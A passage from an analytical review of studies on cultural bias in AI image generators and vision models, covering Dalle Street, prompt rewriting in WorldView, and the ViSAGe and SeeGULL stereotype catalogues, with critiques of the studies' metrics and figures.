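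The regional mix matters less. Southern Asia makes up 20% of the Dollar Street photographs and 7% of the generated images, and the other subregions differ less. If a model were equally accurate on each subregion in both sets, the difference in mix could change its overall score by at most 29 points, and only if it got everything right in the subregions that are more common in Dalle Street and everything wrong in the rest. The mix therefore can't explain all of LLaVA's 41-point difference, and its actual effect is probably much smaller than this maximum. LLaVA often answers "South America", which would have helped it on Dollar Street, where that subregion is more common.

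Refusals came mainly from GPT-4V, so they don't explain LLaVA's gap either. They could have widened or narrowed GPT-4V's gap, depending on which images it refused more often.

*Polytropos* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the circularity argument. Five models described 374 museum objects from photographs, and an image generator redrew each object from each description. A recogniser, GPT-4.1-mini, then named the object's culture from the generated image alone. Its answers matched the museum's record slightly more often for the redrawn images (54.6% to 59.1%, depending on which model wrote the description) than for the original photographs (52.1%). However, it almost never identified a redrawn image as the particular object described.

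These gains are small, and for three of the five models they are within the margin of error. They don't seem to come from the generator alone, since images made from museum curators' descriptions showed no gain. The largest gain, 7 points, came when GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the descriptions and judged the pictures. This is what we would expect if the circularity argument were right, but descriptions by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, from a different company, led to a gain of 5.6 points.

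Based on this evidence, I think clearer and more typical scenes probably explain most of the 41 points, with shared associations adding an unknown amount.

Researchers could separate the two by asking people to rate how typical the Dollar Street photographs are, using the same question as for the generated images. If models did as well on highly typical photographs as on generated images, shared associations would add little to the explanation.

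### Objects, colours and crowds

Mukherjee and colleagues also examined which associations the images contain. GPT-4V listed the objects in each image, with details such as colour and number, and GPT-4 Turbo condensed the lists. The researchers then used tf-idf to pick out each country's distinctive objects.

The researchers report over 18,000 unique artifacts. The exact figure, 18,212, is the sum of the 67 countries' lists before the tf-idf step, so a red apple on 20 lists counts 20 times. Without adjectives such as "red", the total falls to 10,035. After tf-idf, 4,019 items have unusually high or low scores, and a low score means an object is not distinctive. The cut-offs are 0.47 and 3.01, but the formula in the paper can't produce a score above 1. The researchers presumably used another version, perhaps the one with a logarithm.

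For the human check, three people looked at 100 images, each with a selection of the objects that GPT-4V had listed. They judged over 90% of the objects to be present, but only 60% to 70% to be culturally relevant. The 90% figure suggests that GPT-4V rarely invented objects, but it is probably inflated because the researchers counted only cases where an annotator had marked at least two objects as present. The check also can't show which objects GPT-4V missed.

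The second figure is harder to use. It doesn't show how many of the distinctive objects are relevant, because the researchers drew objects at random from everything GPT-4V had listed for the image, including ordinary ones such as tables and cups. The annotators also knew which country the image was meant to show, and someone who sees a rug labelled "Kyrgyzstan" may well call it relevant without knowing anything about Kyrgyz rugs.

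Some of the published examples can't have come from the Dalle Street images. The list of interesting associations includes kimono, sushi and tatami for Japan, and has entries for Germany and Morocco, but none of these three countries is among the 67. The toga, a Roman garment, is also listed as associated with Greece.

Even a perfect list of objects wouldn't show which ones led a model to its answer. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer by applying tf-idf to the words models wrote while working out where a Google Street View scene was. "Gingko" stood out for Japan and "tram tracks" for Switzerland. For Taiwan, the leading term in Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning was "Japanese". A model's written reasoning may differ from whatever produced its answer, so a more direct test would be to remove the gingko from the picture and see whether the answer changes.

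The researchers averaged the pixel colours of each country's Dalle Street images and compared them with the average for the whole set. Greek images were bluer than average and Dutch ones redder, probably because of the sea and tulip fields. GPT-4V also counted the people in each image. African scenes tended to have more than ten people and European ones fewer than five. Annotators mostly confirmed the counts, so the difference is really in the images. The researchers wonder whether it reflects an idea of African societies as collectivist. They also note that the counts don't follow real population densities, but household size would be a more relevant comparison for a picture of a kitchen.

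### Editing an image to suit another country

CultureAdapt, the last part of the study, uses such associations to change an image's apparent country. GPT-4V lists the objects in a picture, Grounding DINO locates them, and Stable Diffusion 2 redraws those areas with the target country's name in the prompt. This can turn a Greek scene into an Indian one with roughly the same layout.

Mukherjee and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely each image matched the names of the original and target countries. An edit succeeded if it made the image match the original country's name less and the target's more. CultureAdapt succeeded in 54% of cases, against 50% for an earlier method called cap-edit. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on the American images, where CultureAdapt succeeded in 50% of cases and cap-edit in 28%. On images from the other four countries, Brazil,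 India, Nigeria and Turkey, cap-edit was slightly ahead, with 56% against 55%. Three people who compared edits of 100 images rated the two methods about equally for cultural relevance and for keeping the layout.

CLIP may be a poor judge of cultural relevance. In *CAIRE*, Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people in ten countries to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant images were to their own country. Half of the 400 images were generated and half came from the web. CLIP's ratings had almost no correlation with people's (−0.02 for the web images and 0.11 for the generated ones). However, CLIP had to choose between sentences such as "This image is highly relevant to Brazil", and it might do better with a bare country name, as in the CultureAdapt test.

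Yayavaram and colleagues propose a replacement, CAIRe. It matches the image to an entry in a knowledge base of six million things, then gives a language model or multimodal model the corresponding Wikipedia article and asks for a rating from 1 to 5 for each culture. The best version's ratings had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.66 for web images and 0.56 for generated ones. Much of this correlation came from the multimodal model itself, which reached 0.61 and 0.52 without the article.

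All three multimodal models tested without articles agreed with people less on the generated images than on the web images, although the generated images were easier in Dalle Street. A model may therefore be good at naming the country in the prompt used to generate an image, but less good at judging how well the image suits that country in the eyes of people who live there. The correlations could also be lower because the ratings of the generated images varied less, since correlations tend to fall when ratings vary less.

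### Newer models and real photographs

Models have become much better at placing real photographs since 2024. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared 25 models and found that GPT-4o named the right country for 75.8% of photographs. In *GeoAgent*'s test of 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities, GPT-5 Mini named the right country 80.4% of the time from a single panorama and 81.2% when it could move around. Six volunteers who could also move around were right 36.6% of the time. The other models ranged from 33% to 67% on still images.

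Memorised photographs don't seem to explain such results. In *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025), models named the right city for 84.6% of Street View images from 2019 and 82.5% of those from 2024, which they were less likely to have seen in training.

These results weaken one version of the circularity argument, that models do well only on images drawn by another model. The Street View images are photographs, so their labels don't depend on how a generator depicts a country. But they also show road signs, shop names and which side of the road people drive on, which help a model identify the country but reveal little about how people live. None of these studies repeated the Dollar Street test, so it isn't clear how well current models would identify the country from a photograph of household objects such as cups.

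Regional differences have also persisted. *Where on Earth?* (2025) found scores up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. In the GeoAgent test with four-way panoramas, five of the six models guessed significantly closer to the true location in developed countries. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) asked models which region an everyday item belongs to, and suggests that they fall back on well-documented regions when unsure. In one text version of the question, average accuracy was 77.4% for the United States and 35.5% for North Korea.

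Tests that require more than identifying a place are still difficult for models. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models could often describe a cultural concept but not recognise it in a picture. GPT-5.2 recognised 41.0% of the concepts it had described correctly, compared with 18.8% of those it hadn't.

In *Pothen*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to identify 750 museum objects from images. The models gave the right culture for 44% to 65% of the objects, but no model got the title, culture, period, origin and maker all correct for more than 7.9%. When the models were wrong, their answers tended to match the object's style. One model correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American firm, as the maker of a compote dish but assigned the dish to European culture.

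## WorldView: how rewritten prompts put national clichés into generated images

A language model rewrote the Dalle Street prompts before DALL-E 3 drew the images, so either system could have added the clichés. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines what the language model adds.

Companies rewrite prompts mainly because more detailed prompts tend to produce better pictures. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for customers who used DALL-E 3 through the Azure cloud service, gives the example "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewritten prompt has more than 80 words and adds a sunset, the Space Needle and the snowy peak of Mount Rainier.

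OpenAI also used rewriting to reduce bias. In an early trial of DALL-E 3, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe a wider range of people. But OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) warns that automatic rewriting may carry "inherent biases".

Azure customers could not turn off prompt rewriting for DALL-E 3. Google's Imagen 4 rewrites prompts by default, but developers can turn this off, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. In OpenAI's newer image tool, a language model still revises the prompt automatically, and the developer receives the revised text, according to OpenAI's *Image generation*. People who use the ordinary websites usually don't see the revised prompt.

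### The WorldView prompts

To build the prompt collection WorldView, Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short English prompts for everyday subjects, such as "a living room" and "a family". The prompts cover 14 areas of life, including housing, politics, work and religion, with 20 prompts for each. The researchers added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, so the generators received "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They used 31 pairs of a language and a place, with some places paired with several languages, such as Switzerland with German, French and Italian. Including the 280 originals, which name no country, WorldView has 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts.

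The researchers sent all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the rewritten prompts along with the images. DALL-E 3 refused many of the political prompts. It refused 72% of those about China, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. The researchers had planned to include xAI's generator, but xAI stopped returning the rewritten prompts around March 2026.

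Some of the rewritten prompts contained exaggerated national clichés. For an opposition politician in Australia, the rewrite for DALL-E 3 put the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. A person doing sports in Egypt became a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. GPT-Image-1.5's rewrite placed a Finnish lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings.

### Markedness and flattening

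The markedness score measures how much naming a country changes the rewrite. Urman and colleagues embed the rewrite with no country named and the rewrite for the country, then subtract the cosine similarity of the two embeddings from 1.

Suppose the rewrite of "a living room" has the embedding (3, 4). If the rewrite for the United States has the embedding (24, 7), the similarity is 100/(5 × 25) = 0.8 and the markedness score is 0.2. If the rewrite for Finland has the embedding (5, 0), the similarity is 15/(5 × 5) = 0.6 and the score is 0.4. A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a living room in Finland may well need a different description. Urman and colleagues want to know which countries the systems treat as close to the default.

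The flattening score measures whether the rewriting keeps adding the same few words for a country, whatever the subject. It uses only added words, leaving out place names, and is the mean of two shares:

- Term prevalence is the share of the different words added for a country that are distinctive of it, meaning that their tf-idf scores are above a threshold.
- Term spread is the share of the country's prompts in which the rewriting added at least one of its ten most distinctive words.

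Suppose a system rewrites ten prompts about Finland and adds 40 different words, eight of them distinctive. Prevalence is 8/40 = 0.2. If nine of the ten rewrites contain "snow", "pine" or another of the top ten words, spread is 0.9 and the flattening score is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. If 16 of the 40 words are distinctive for another country, but only three of the ten rewrites contain any of the top ten, the score is (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35.

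The ordinary mean of prevalence and spread doesn't penalise imbalance between the two, although Urman and colleagues write that they chose it for that purpose and that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening. Shares of 0.2 and 0.9 give the same score as two shares of 0.55. A geometric mean, the square root of the product, would lower the first result to 0.42. The researchers also set the threshold so that about a quarter of all tf-idf scores exceed it, which keeps average prevalence near 25% regardless of what the rewrites contain. Differences in the flattening score therefore probably come mostly from spread.

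### Snow for Finland, tacos for Mexico

The United States had the lowest markedness on all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 on DALL-E 3. Countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high.

Language probably explains part of this gap, because the prompts without a country were in English, as were those for the United States and the United Kingdom. It can't explain all of it, since Germany, whose prompts were in German, came right after the United Kingdom. Rewriting is also partly random, so two rewrites of the same prompt would differ somewhat. Urman and colleagues analysed only one rewrite per prompt, so it isn't clear how much of a score of 0.21 comes from this variation.

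The flattening scores were highest for Switzerland and the Nordic countries. Finland reached 0.55 on GPT-Image-1.5 with prompts in Swedish, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 on every system in all three languages. Only 15% to 22% of the words added for these countries were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewrites. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest scores on average. So the flattening isn't limited to poor or non-Western countries.

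The table gives the five most distinctive words for some of the countries.

| Country | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (in Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera |
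| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

For Finland, seven of the top ten words are the same on all three systems. For Mexico, all three top-ten lists include "tacos", "colonial", "papel" and "picado" ("papel picado" is the cut-paper bunting that Mexicans hang at festivals). "Sombrero" and "mariachi" are in the top ten for DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 but not for GPT-Image-1.5.

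Snow is common in Finland, so a single rewritten prompt that adds it is hardly wrong. But the prompts also cover advertising and family life, and if most of the pictures showed winter scenery, they would suggest that it is always winter in Finland.

### Testing whether the rewriting changes the images

An image generator might draw a cliché even if the prompt doesn't mention it. To test whether rewriting the prompts makes a difference, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites of them to two generators that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, keeping all other settings the same. They used only the English prompts, which cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, plus those with no country. A multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then described each image, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

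The rewritten prompts produced more clichéd images. The share of descriptions of Flux's British images that contained the word "union", as in the Union Jack, rose from 11.7% with the original prompts to 40.1% with the rewritten ones. For SDXL, it rose from 2.2% to 18.2%. Double-decker buses also became more common in both models' British images. In descriptions of Flux's Australian images, the share containing "desert" rose from 0% to 14.3%.

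Markedness also rose, and the increase was significant in every case except India with SDXL. This is weaker evidence of clichés than the word counts, because a longer prompt adds detail, and any detail can move a picture away from the default. With Flux, the typical increase was largest for the United States, which had the least distinctive rewrites.

Some of the published flattening scores for these images are above 1, which is impossible for a mean of two shares, so they are probably sums. This makes the scores hard to use as published, but their relative changes are still informative. The United Kingdom's score rose by 52% with Flux and 34% with SDXL, while India's rose by only 2% and 4%.

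India is a partial exception because Flux already added clichés without rewriting. Its images from the original prompts featured bindis, dhotis and curry, and the rewrites brought in marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (floor patterns made with coloured powder). With SDXL, the rewriting may have replaced one cliché, dirt roads, with others. "Unpaved" appeared in 6.7% of the descriptions of Indian images from the original prompts and in none of those from the rewrites.

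The test shows that rewriting can cause clichés in images, but it covers only four English-speaking countries and one system's rewrites. A model also wrote the image descriptions, and it may have its own stereotypes. Urman and colleagues informally checked 150 descriptions of images from the three commercial systems and found no invented cultural details, but they did not ask people from the four countries to judge the pictures.

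The test also doesn't show how much the rewriting contributes in the commercial systems, whose image models may respond differently. For DALL-E 3, the best available figure is that, on average, 44% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of its images for a country were also among the most distinctive words in the rewrites. The image model might have drawn some of those things without the rewriting, so this figure doesn't measure the rewriting's effect.

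### Does the language of the prompt matter?

Most of WorldView's prompts differ from the originals in both language and country, so the main results can't separate the two effects. Places that appear in more than one language make it possible to separate them partly. For DALL-E 3, nine of the ten most distinctive words for Finland were the same whether the prompt was in Finnish or Swedish, which suggests that the name of the country mattered more than the language.

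Urman and colleagues ran a separate test on Switzerland. They gave the two generators prompts in German, French or Italian, the same prompts in English, and rewrites of the English ones. Changing the language mostly altered details with no obvious link to Switzerland, such as billboards, while rewriting the prompts added lederhosen and fondue.

Language has a much stronger effect on some open generators. *SoS* used prompts for people of 171 cultural identities, such as "a German person", in 14 languages. The researchers measured whether each picture was closer to the average picture for the prompt's language or to the average for the identity named in the prompt. Language had the stronger effect on average in six of the seven generators, though only barely in Kandinsky 3. Prompts in Finnish often produced pictures of snowy forests, whatever nationality they named.

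The seventh generator, AltDiffusion, mostly followed the named identity, except in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not trained it on. A generator that can interpret little of a prompt may detect little more than the language it is written in.

Rewriting may hide this problem in commercial systems. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, so their image models presumably never processed Finnish. A Finnish user could still get a snowy forest, but only because the language model had added it to the English prompt.

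A study of newer systems found that prompt language had little effect on a different aspect of culture, the values conveyed by pictures of ordinary situations. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested six generators, with their prompt rewriting on where they had it. They scored each value from −1 to 1, based on details such as whether a teacher appears as an authority or as an equal. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese changed no average score by more than 0.09. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States had a larger effect, raising the score for hierarchy by 0.31 with English prompts. In one example, a guest bowed slightly and used both hands to offer something to an older host.

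The two studies are compatible. *SoS* tested older, open models and measured overall visual similarity, while Lyu and colleagues used more recent systems and ignored scenery and clothing unless they were relevant to a value. A picture could gain a snowy forest without any change in how the people in it treat each other.

### What this means for image sets like Dalle Street

Suppose an image in Dalle Street shows a Mongolian kitchen in a ger. The word "typical" in the template may have led to the ger, the language model may have written "inside a ger" into the prompt, or the image model may have drawn one because of the word "Mongolia". An annotator who sees only the picture and its label can judge whether the picture is a cliché but can't tell which of these happened, so the rating doesn't show which part of the system the developers would have to fix.

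The same problem affects what Mukherjee and colleagues infer from the images, such as their suggested link between crowded African scenes and collectivism. If the rewritten prompts for Ghana often described large family gatherings, the crowds may have come from the prompts.

Prompt rewriting is another possible source of circularity. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write the prompts for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. If a similar model rewrote the Dalle Street prompts, GPT-4V was guessing the origin of images generated from a closely related model's descriptions. This can't have helped GPT-4V much, since LLaVA did better on the same images.

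Nobody seems to have tested how much rewriting affected the images in Dalle Street. Mukherjee and colleagues do not discuss the rewritten prompts, and WorldView includes only 18 of their 67 countries. Of those 18, only Cameroon is in sub-Saharan Africa. Their template may have encouraged the language model to add clichés, because it asked for a scene that was "culturally accurate and detailed". According to *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the company advised developers who wanted less rewriting to tell the model not to add any detail.

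The simplest check would be to count how many of the rewritten prompts for Mongolian kitchens mention a ger. DALL-E 3 returned the rewritten text with each image, so the researchers may still have it. If they didn't save it, they can't produce it again with the same system, because Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026 and OpenAI has removed it from its service for developers, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3*.

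## ViSAGe: checking images of people against a list of known stereotypes

Urman and colleagues' lists of distinctive words don't show whether anyone holds the matching stereotypes. In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) instead started with a list of stereotypes that people had already recognised and checked whether these appeared in generated images of people.

### Building the catalogue

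The list came from *SeeGULL*, a catalogue of stereotypes about nationalities by Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023). They collected 100 known stereotypes, each written as a nationality and an attribute, and showed them two at a time to three language models (PaLM, GPT-3 and T0), which generated more in the same form. After removing duplicates, they had 80,977 candidates, including some about US and Indian states. Many were noise, so they ranked the candidates with a version of tf-idf and kept the top 1,000 for each of eight world regions.

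Three people living in the region then said whether each candidate stereotype was common in society, not whether they believed it. The main catalogue consists of the 7,750 pairs about nationalities that at least one of the three recognised. All three recognised only 1,171 of these, or 15%.

The 89 annotators knew the regions better than the individual countries. They came from 16 countries, while the catalogue covers 178. East Asia and South-East Asia counted as one region, so the annotators who judged the stereotypes about Mongolians may never have been to Mongolia.

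The researchers also consulted people who identified with a nationality from the region but lived in North America. The two groups often knew different stereotypes, so a list compiled from only one group would have missed some. All three annotators in North America recognised the stereotype that Indians smell bad, but none of the three in South Asia did. Two of the three in East Asia recognised "greedy" as a stereotype of the Japanese, but nobody in the North American group did.

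### Attributes that a picture can show

Many of the 1,994 different attributes in the catalogue, such as "kind" and "talkative", are hard to see in a picture. For ViSAGe, three annotators in the United States, who identified as Asian, European and North American, rated how strongly they agreed that each attribute "can be visually depicted in an image". Jha and colleagues kept only the 385 attributes, about a fifth, for which all three agreed or strongly agreed.

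The attributes that passed this strict rule include objects like sombreros. "Poor" and "fashionable" also passed because the annotators thought viewers could infer them from visual clues.

The 385 attributes are spread unevenly. Australians have 63 and Mexicans 46, while about 30 nationalities, including Mongolians, have just one. The check is therefore much more thorough for images of Australians than for images of Mongolians.

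### Ticking attributes without a label

The researchers generated the images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022. They used three short prompts for each nationality, such as "a photo of" a Mongolian person, and made five images with each prompt. That gave 15 images for each of 135 nationalities, or 2,025 in total.

For each image, annotators saw the nationality's stereotypical attributes mixed with an equal number of random visual attributes that SeeGULL does not link to that nationality. The attributes appeared five at a time. Annotators ticked every attribute they could see in the image and drew a box around the evidence, or chose "None of the above". Three people judged each of the 40,057 image-attribute pairs. All the annotators lived in the United States but identified with different nationalities.

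ViSAGe's annotators did not see the nationality, whereas Dalle Street's raters saw the country label. Someone who sees "Bangladeshi" under a portrait may tick "poor" because they know the stereotype. Without the label, they have to find a sign of poverty in the picture. Hiding the label only partly prevents this bias, because a face or a garment may still suggest Bangladesh, and the stereotype can then influence the answer.

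The random attributes show how often annotators tick words that have no known link to the nationality. If annotators ticked 12% of the stereotypical attributes, the images could be stereotypical, or the annotators could be ticking 12% of everything. Comparing the rates for stereotypical and random attributes helps to distinguish these explanations, though careless ticks still distort the result. Suppose the true rates are 12% and 4%, a ratio of 3. If careless ticks add five percentage points to both, the rates become 17% and 9%, and the ratio falls to 1.9.

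Another advantage of the task is that annotators didn't have to decide what "stereotypical" means. They only had to say whether a picture contained, for instance, a sombrero. *CuRe* (2025) asked people to rate how stereotypical generated images were, and had to add examples to the instructions after a pilot showed that people understood "stereotypical" very differently.

### Likelihood and stereotypical tendency

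If annotators saw an attribute *n* times across a nationality's images and ticked it *k* times, its likelihood is *k*/*n*. The likelihood of "poor" in the Bangladeshi images was about 0.5. With 15 images and three annotators, *n* would be 45, so they would have ticked "poor" about 22 times.

Jha and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of a nationality's stereotypical attributes, did the same for its random ones, and divided:

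stereotypical tendency = average stereotypical likelihood ÷ average random likelihood

For Japan, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06, so the stereotypical tendency is 2. The researchers left out nationalities with only one visual attribute and published results for 105 entries, including these:

| Entry | Stereotypical likelihood | Random likelihood | Stereotypical tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togolese | 0.35 | 0.00 | infinite |
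| Thailand | 0.01 | 0.00 | infinite |
| Sudanese | 0.38 | 0.01 | 27.36 |
| Nigerian | 0.08 | 0.00 | 27.30 |
| Nepali | 0.32 | 0.05 | 5.94 |
| Japan | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| Nepal | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Spain | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

On average, stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear in an image as random ones, with published likelihoods averaging about 12% and 4%. Annotators therefore usually did not see a given stereotype in a given image.

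The ratio is infinite for 20 entries because annotators ticked none of the random attributes. This makes Togo and Thailand look equally stereotyped, although the stereotypical likelihood was 35% for Togo and only 1% for Thailand. Ratios with a tiny denominator are almost as misleading. Liberia's ratio is 75, and its likelihoods are consistent with 75 ticks for stereotypical attributes and one for a random attribute. In that case, a second random tick would have halved the ratio. Nigeria and Sudan have nearly the same ratio, but annotators saw Sudanese stereotypes almost five times as often as Nigerian ones. Subtracting the random likelihood from the stereotypical one would avoid these problems.

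The ratio is below 1 for 18 entries, meaning random attributes appeared more often than stereotypical ones. Spain's images matched random attributes seven times as often as stereotypical ones.

"Nepali" and "Nepal" refer to the same nationality but have ratios of 5.94 and 0.62. SeeGULL lists "Nepali" and "Nepalese" separately, presumably with different attributes, and *SoS* later merged them. The generator may also draw different people for the two words. Such a large gap suggests that a country's ratio depends heavily on which attributes the catalogue includes.

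The ratio also depends on the kind of attribute. For the Sudanese images, the most likely attributes included "thin", "skinny" and "underweight", so one slim figure could count three times. Other attributes among the 385, such as "elephant", would rarely appear in a portrait of anyone. If a nationality's stereotypes describe bodies and its random attributes are mostly objects, the ratio will be high even if the generator draws everyone alike. A fairer test would compare how often annotators tick "thin" for Sudanese and for Norwegian images.

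Jha and colleagues also tried replacing the annotators with software that captioned each image and searched the captions for the stereotypes. Annotators had seen 44.69% of the most distinctive stereotypes this method found. For Indian images, the captions mentioned cows and elephants that weren't necessarily there.

### How offensive the images are

SeeGULL also includes ratings of how offensive each attribute is when applied to a whole group. Three readers in North America rated each attribute from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). "Gangsters" averaged 4, "poor" 2.3 and "rich" −1. ViSAGe scores a nationality's images by averaging the ratings of the stereotypes that annotators saw in them and multiplying that average by the nationality's stereotypical likelihood.

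Images of people from Africa, South America and South-East Asia tended to have the highest offensiveness scores. Images of Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians scored highest, and those of Australians, Scandinavians and Nepalese scored lowest.

Jordan's place near the top is hard to explain. Its stereotypical likelihood was only 0.02, so its score under the published formula can't exceed 0.08, even if every attribute had the maximum rating of 4. The researchers mapped a normalised version of the score, which may have changed the ranking.

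The scores also measure how offensive the words are, not the pictures, so a dignified portrait of a poor farmer and a degrading one get the same score if annotators tick "poor" for both. Part of the regional pattern comes from the catalogue, where stereotypes about people from sub-Saharan Africa already had the most offensive ratings before anyone generated an image.

### The stereotypical pull

The second study in *ViSAGe* tested whether the generator drifts towards stereotypes when the prompt doesn't mention them or contradicts them. Jha and colleagues call this the stereotypical pull. For each nationality, they compared three sets of images:

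- default images, from prompts such as "a Bangladeshi person"
- stereotyped images, from prompts that add an attribute SeeGULL links to the nationality, such as "poor"
- non-stereotyped images, from prompts that add a visual attribute it does not link to the nationality, such as "rich"

ViSAGe compared the default images for each nationality with a stereotyped set and a non-stereotyped set by averaging the cosine similarities between their CLIP embeddings. For Bangladesh, the default images had a similarity of 0.950 to the stereotyped set and 0.924 to the non-stereotyped set. For Mongolia, the similarities were 0.972 and 0.955. The default images were closer to the stereotyped set for 121 of the 135 nationalities, whereas one might expect about half if there were no pull toward stereotypes. Japan was one of the exceptions, at 0.882 and 0.911.

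Some of this would happen even with an accurate generator. Many Sudanese people have dark skin, so adding "dark" to the prompt shouldn't change the picture much, while adding an unrelated attribute should. The default images would then be closer to the stereotyped set. The count of 121 also includes very small differences.

Comparing the two sets with added attributes can show whether the generator follows a prompt that contradicts the stereotype. Their similarity was 0.910 for Bangladesh and 0.827 for Switzerland, and it was generally higher for countries in the Global South. In the published examples, rich and poor Bangladeshis look much alike, while rich and poor Swiss people are easy to tell apart. The similarity scores are better evidence of a pull toward the stereotype, but they rely on CLIP, which may be worse at distinguishing between images of people from countries that are rare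 in its training data.

### What the check can miss

Annotators can only tick the attributes they are shown, so they can't report a stereotype that is missing from the catalogue. The *SoS* researchers ran into this problem when they compared their own images with SeeGULL's visual stereotypes. With Chinese prompts, the images from FLUX.1 matched 61.9% of the stereotypes listed for China. With Finnish prompts, the images often showed snowy forests but matched no listed stereotypes, because the only one listed for Finland is "sauna".

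Annotators have to interpret terms such as "poor" even when they are on the list. If the only clues in a portrait are a plain shirt and a worn wall, someone in the United States might see poverty where a Bangladeshi sees ordinary clothes. The annotators had lived in different countries, but that doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because their backgrounds did not have to match that of the person shown. In *CulturalFrames*, by contrast, people from the country itself flag stereotypes.

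The check also doesn't separate stereotypes from accurate depictions. If most people in a country wear a certain hat, a generator that accurately shows most of them wearing it will get a high stereotypical tendency. Jha and colleagues leave developers to decide which stereotypical attributes a generator should avoid for its intended use. They also warn against using ViSAGe to declare a model free of stereotypes, because it doesn't cover every way a picture can be stereotypical.

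*OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) addresses the accuracy problem by comparing images with real-world rates. Its stereotype score is the share of images with an attribute minus the share of real people who have it, or zero if the result is negative. The paper gives the share of Iranians who wear turbans as 0.2%. FLUX.1 drew turbans in 38.2% of its images of Iranians, so its score is 38 percentage points.

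This is a better definition, but it needs reliable real-world figures. The published table lists 50% as the true share of Mexicans who wear a sombrero, which can't be right and may be a placeholder. Stable Diffusion 3 scored zero because it drew sombreros on 17.6% of Mexicans, below that 50%. With a realistic rate, its score would have been close to 17.6.

### Newer generators

ViSAGe used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now very old, and left it to others to check whether its results hold for other image generators. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole procedure on a newer generator, but several studies have tested parts of it.

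Dehdashtian and colleagues generated 2,000 images per nationality with each of three open generators and used CLIP to detect the attributes. They conclude that newer generators generally have lower stereotype scores. For Iranians, Indians and Mexicans, Stable Diffusion 3 scored lower than Stable Diffusion 2 on 10 of 15 attributes, but FLUX.1, which is also newer, scored higher than Stable Diffusion 2 on eight. In FLUX.1's images, 84.7% of Mexicans had a moustache, compared with 77.8% in Stable Diffusion 2's and an estimated 25% in reality.

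The regional pattern also appears in commercial systems. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities, such as jogging and cooking. People wore traditional clothes in 31.07% of the DALL-E 3 images and 25.73% of the Gemini images. The Middle East and North Africa had the highest rates overall. Traditional clothes appeared in 19 of Gemini's 21 images of couples from that region cooking at home.

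Some people in the region do cook in traditional clothes, so that figure isn't proof of distortion. The sports images are stronger evidence, because people wore clothes unsuitable for jogging or football in 13.6% of those from DALL-E 3 and 18.21% of those from Gemini, the newer system. But Alsudais made only one image per country and activity with each system, which is too few to judge individual countries.

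The best later evidence for "poor" comes from pictures of objects and places. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used four open generators to produce 160,000 images of things such as houses and cars in 16 countries. A multimodal model rated how wealthy each scene looked, from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury). Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The road was dirt or gravel in 77% of the images of cars in Nigeria.

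The ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with those of people from the countries shown, although the researchers couldn't recruit anyone from Nigeria. FLUX.1 had a smaller gap between countries and a weaker association with poverty, partly because it made nearly everything look polished and in good repair. Its images also varied less in condition than those of the other generators.

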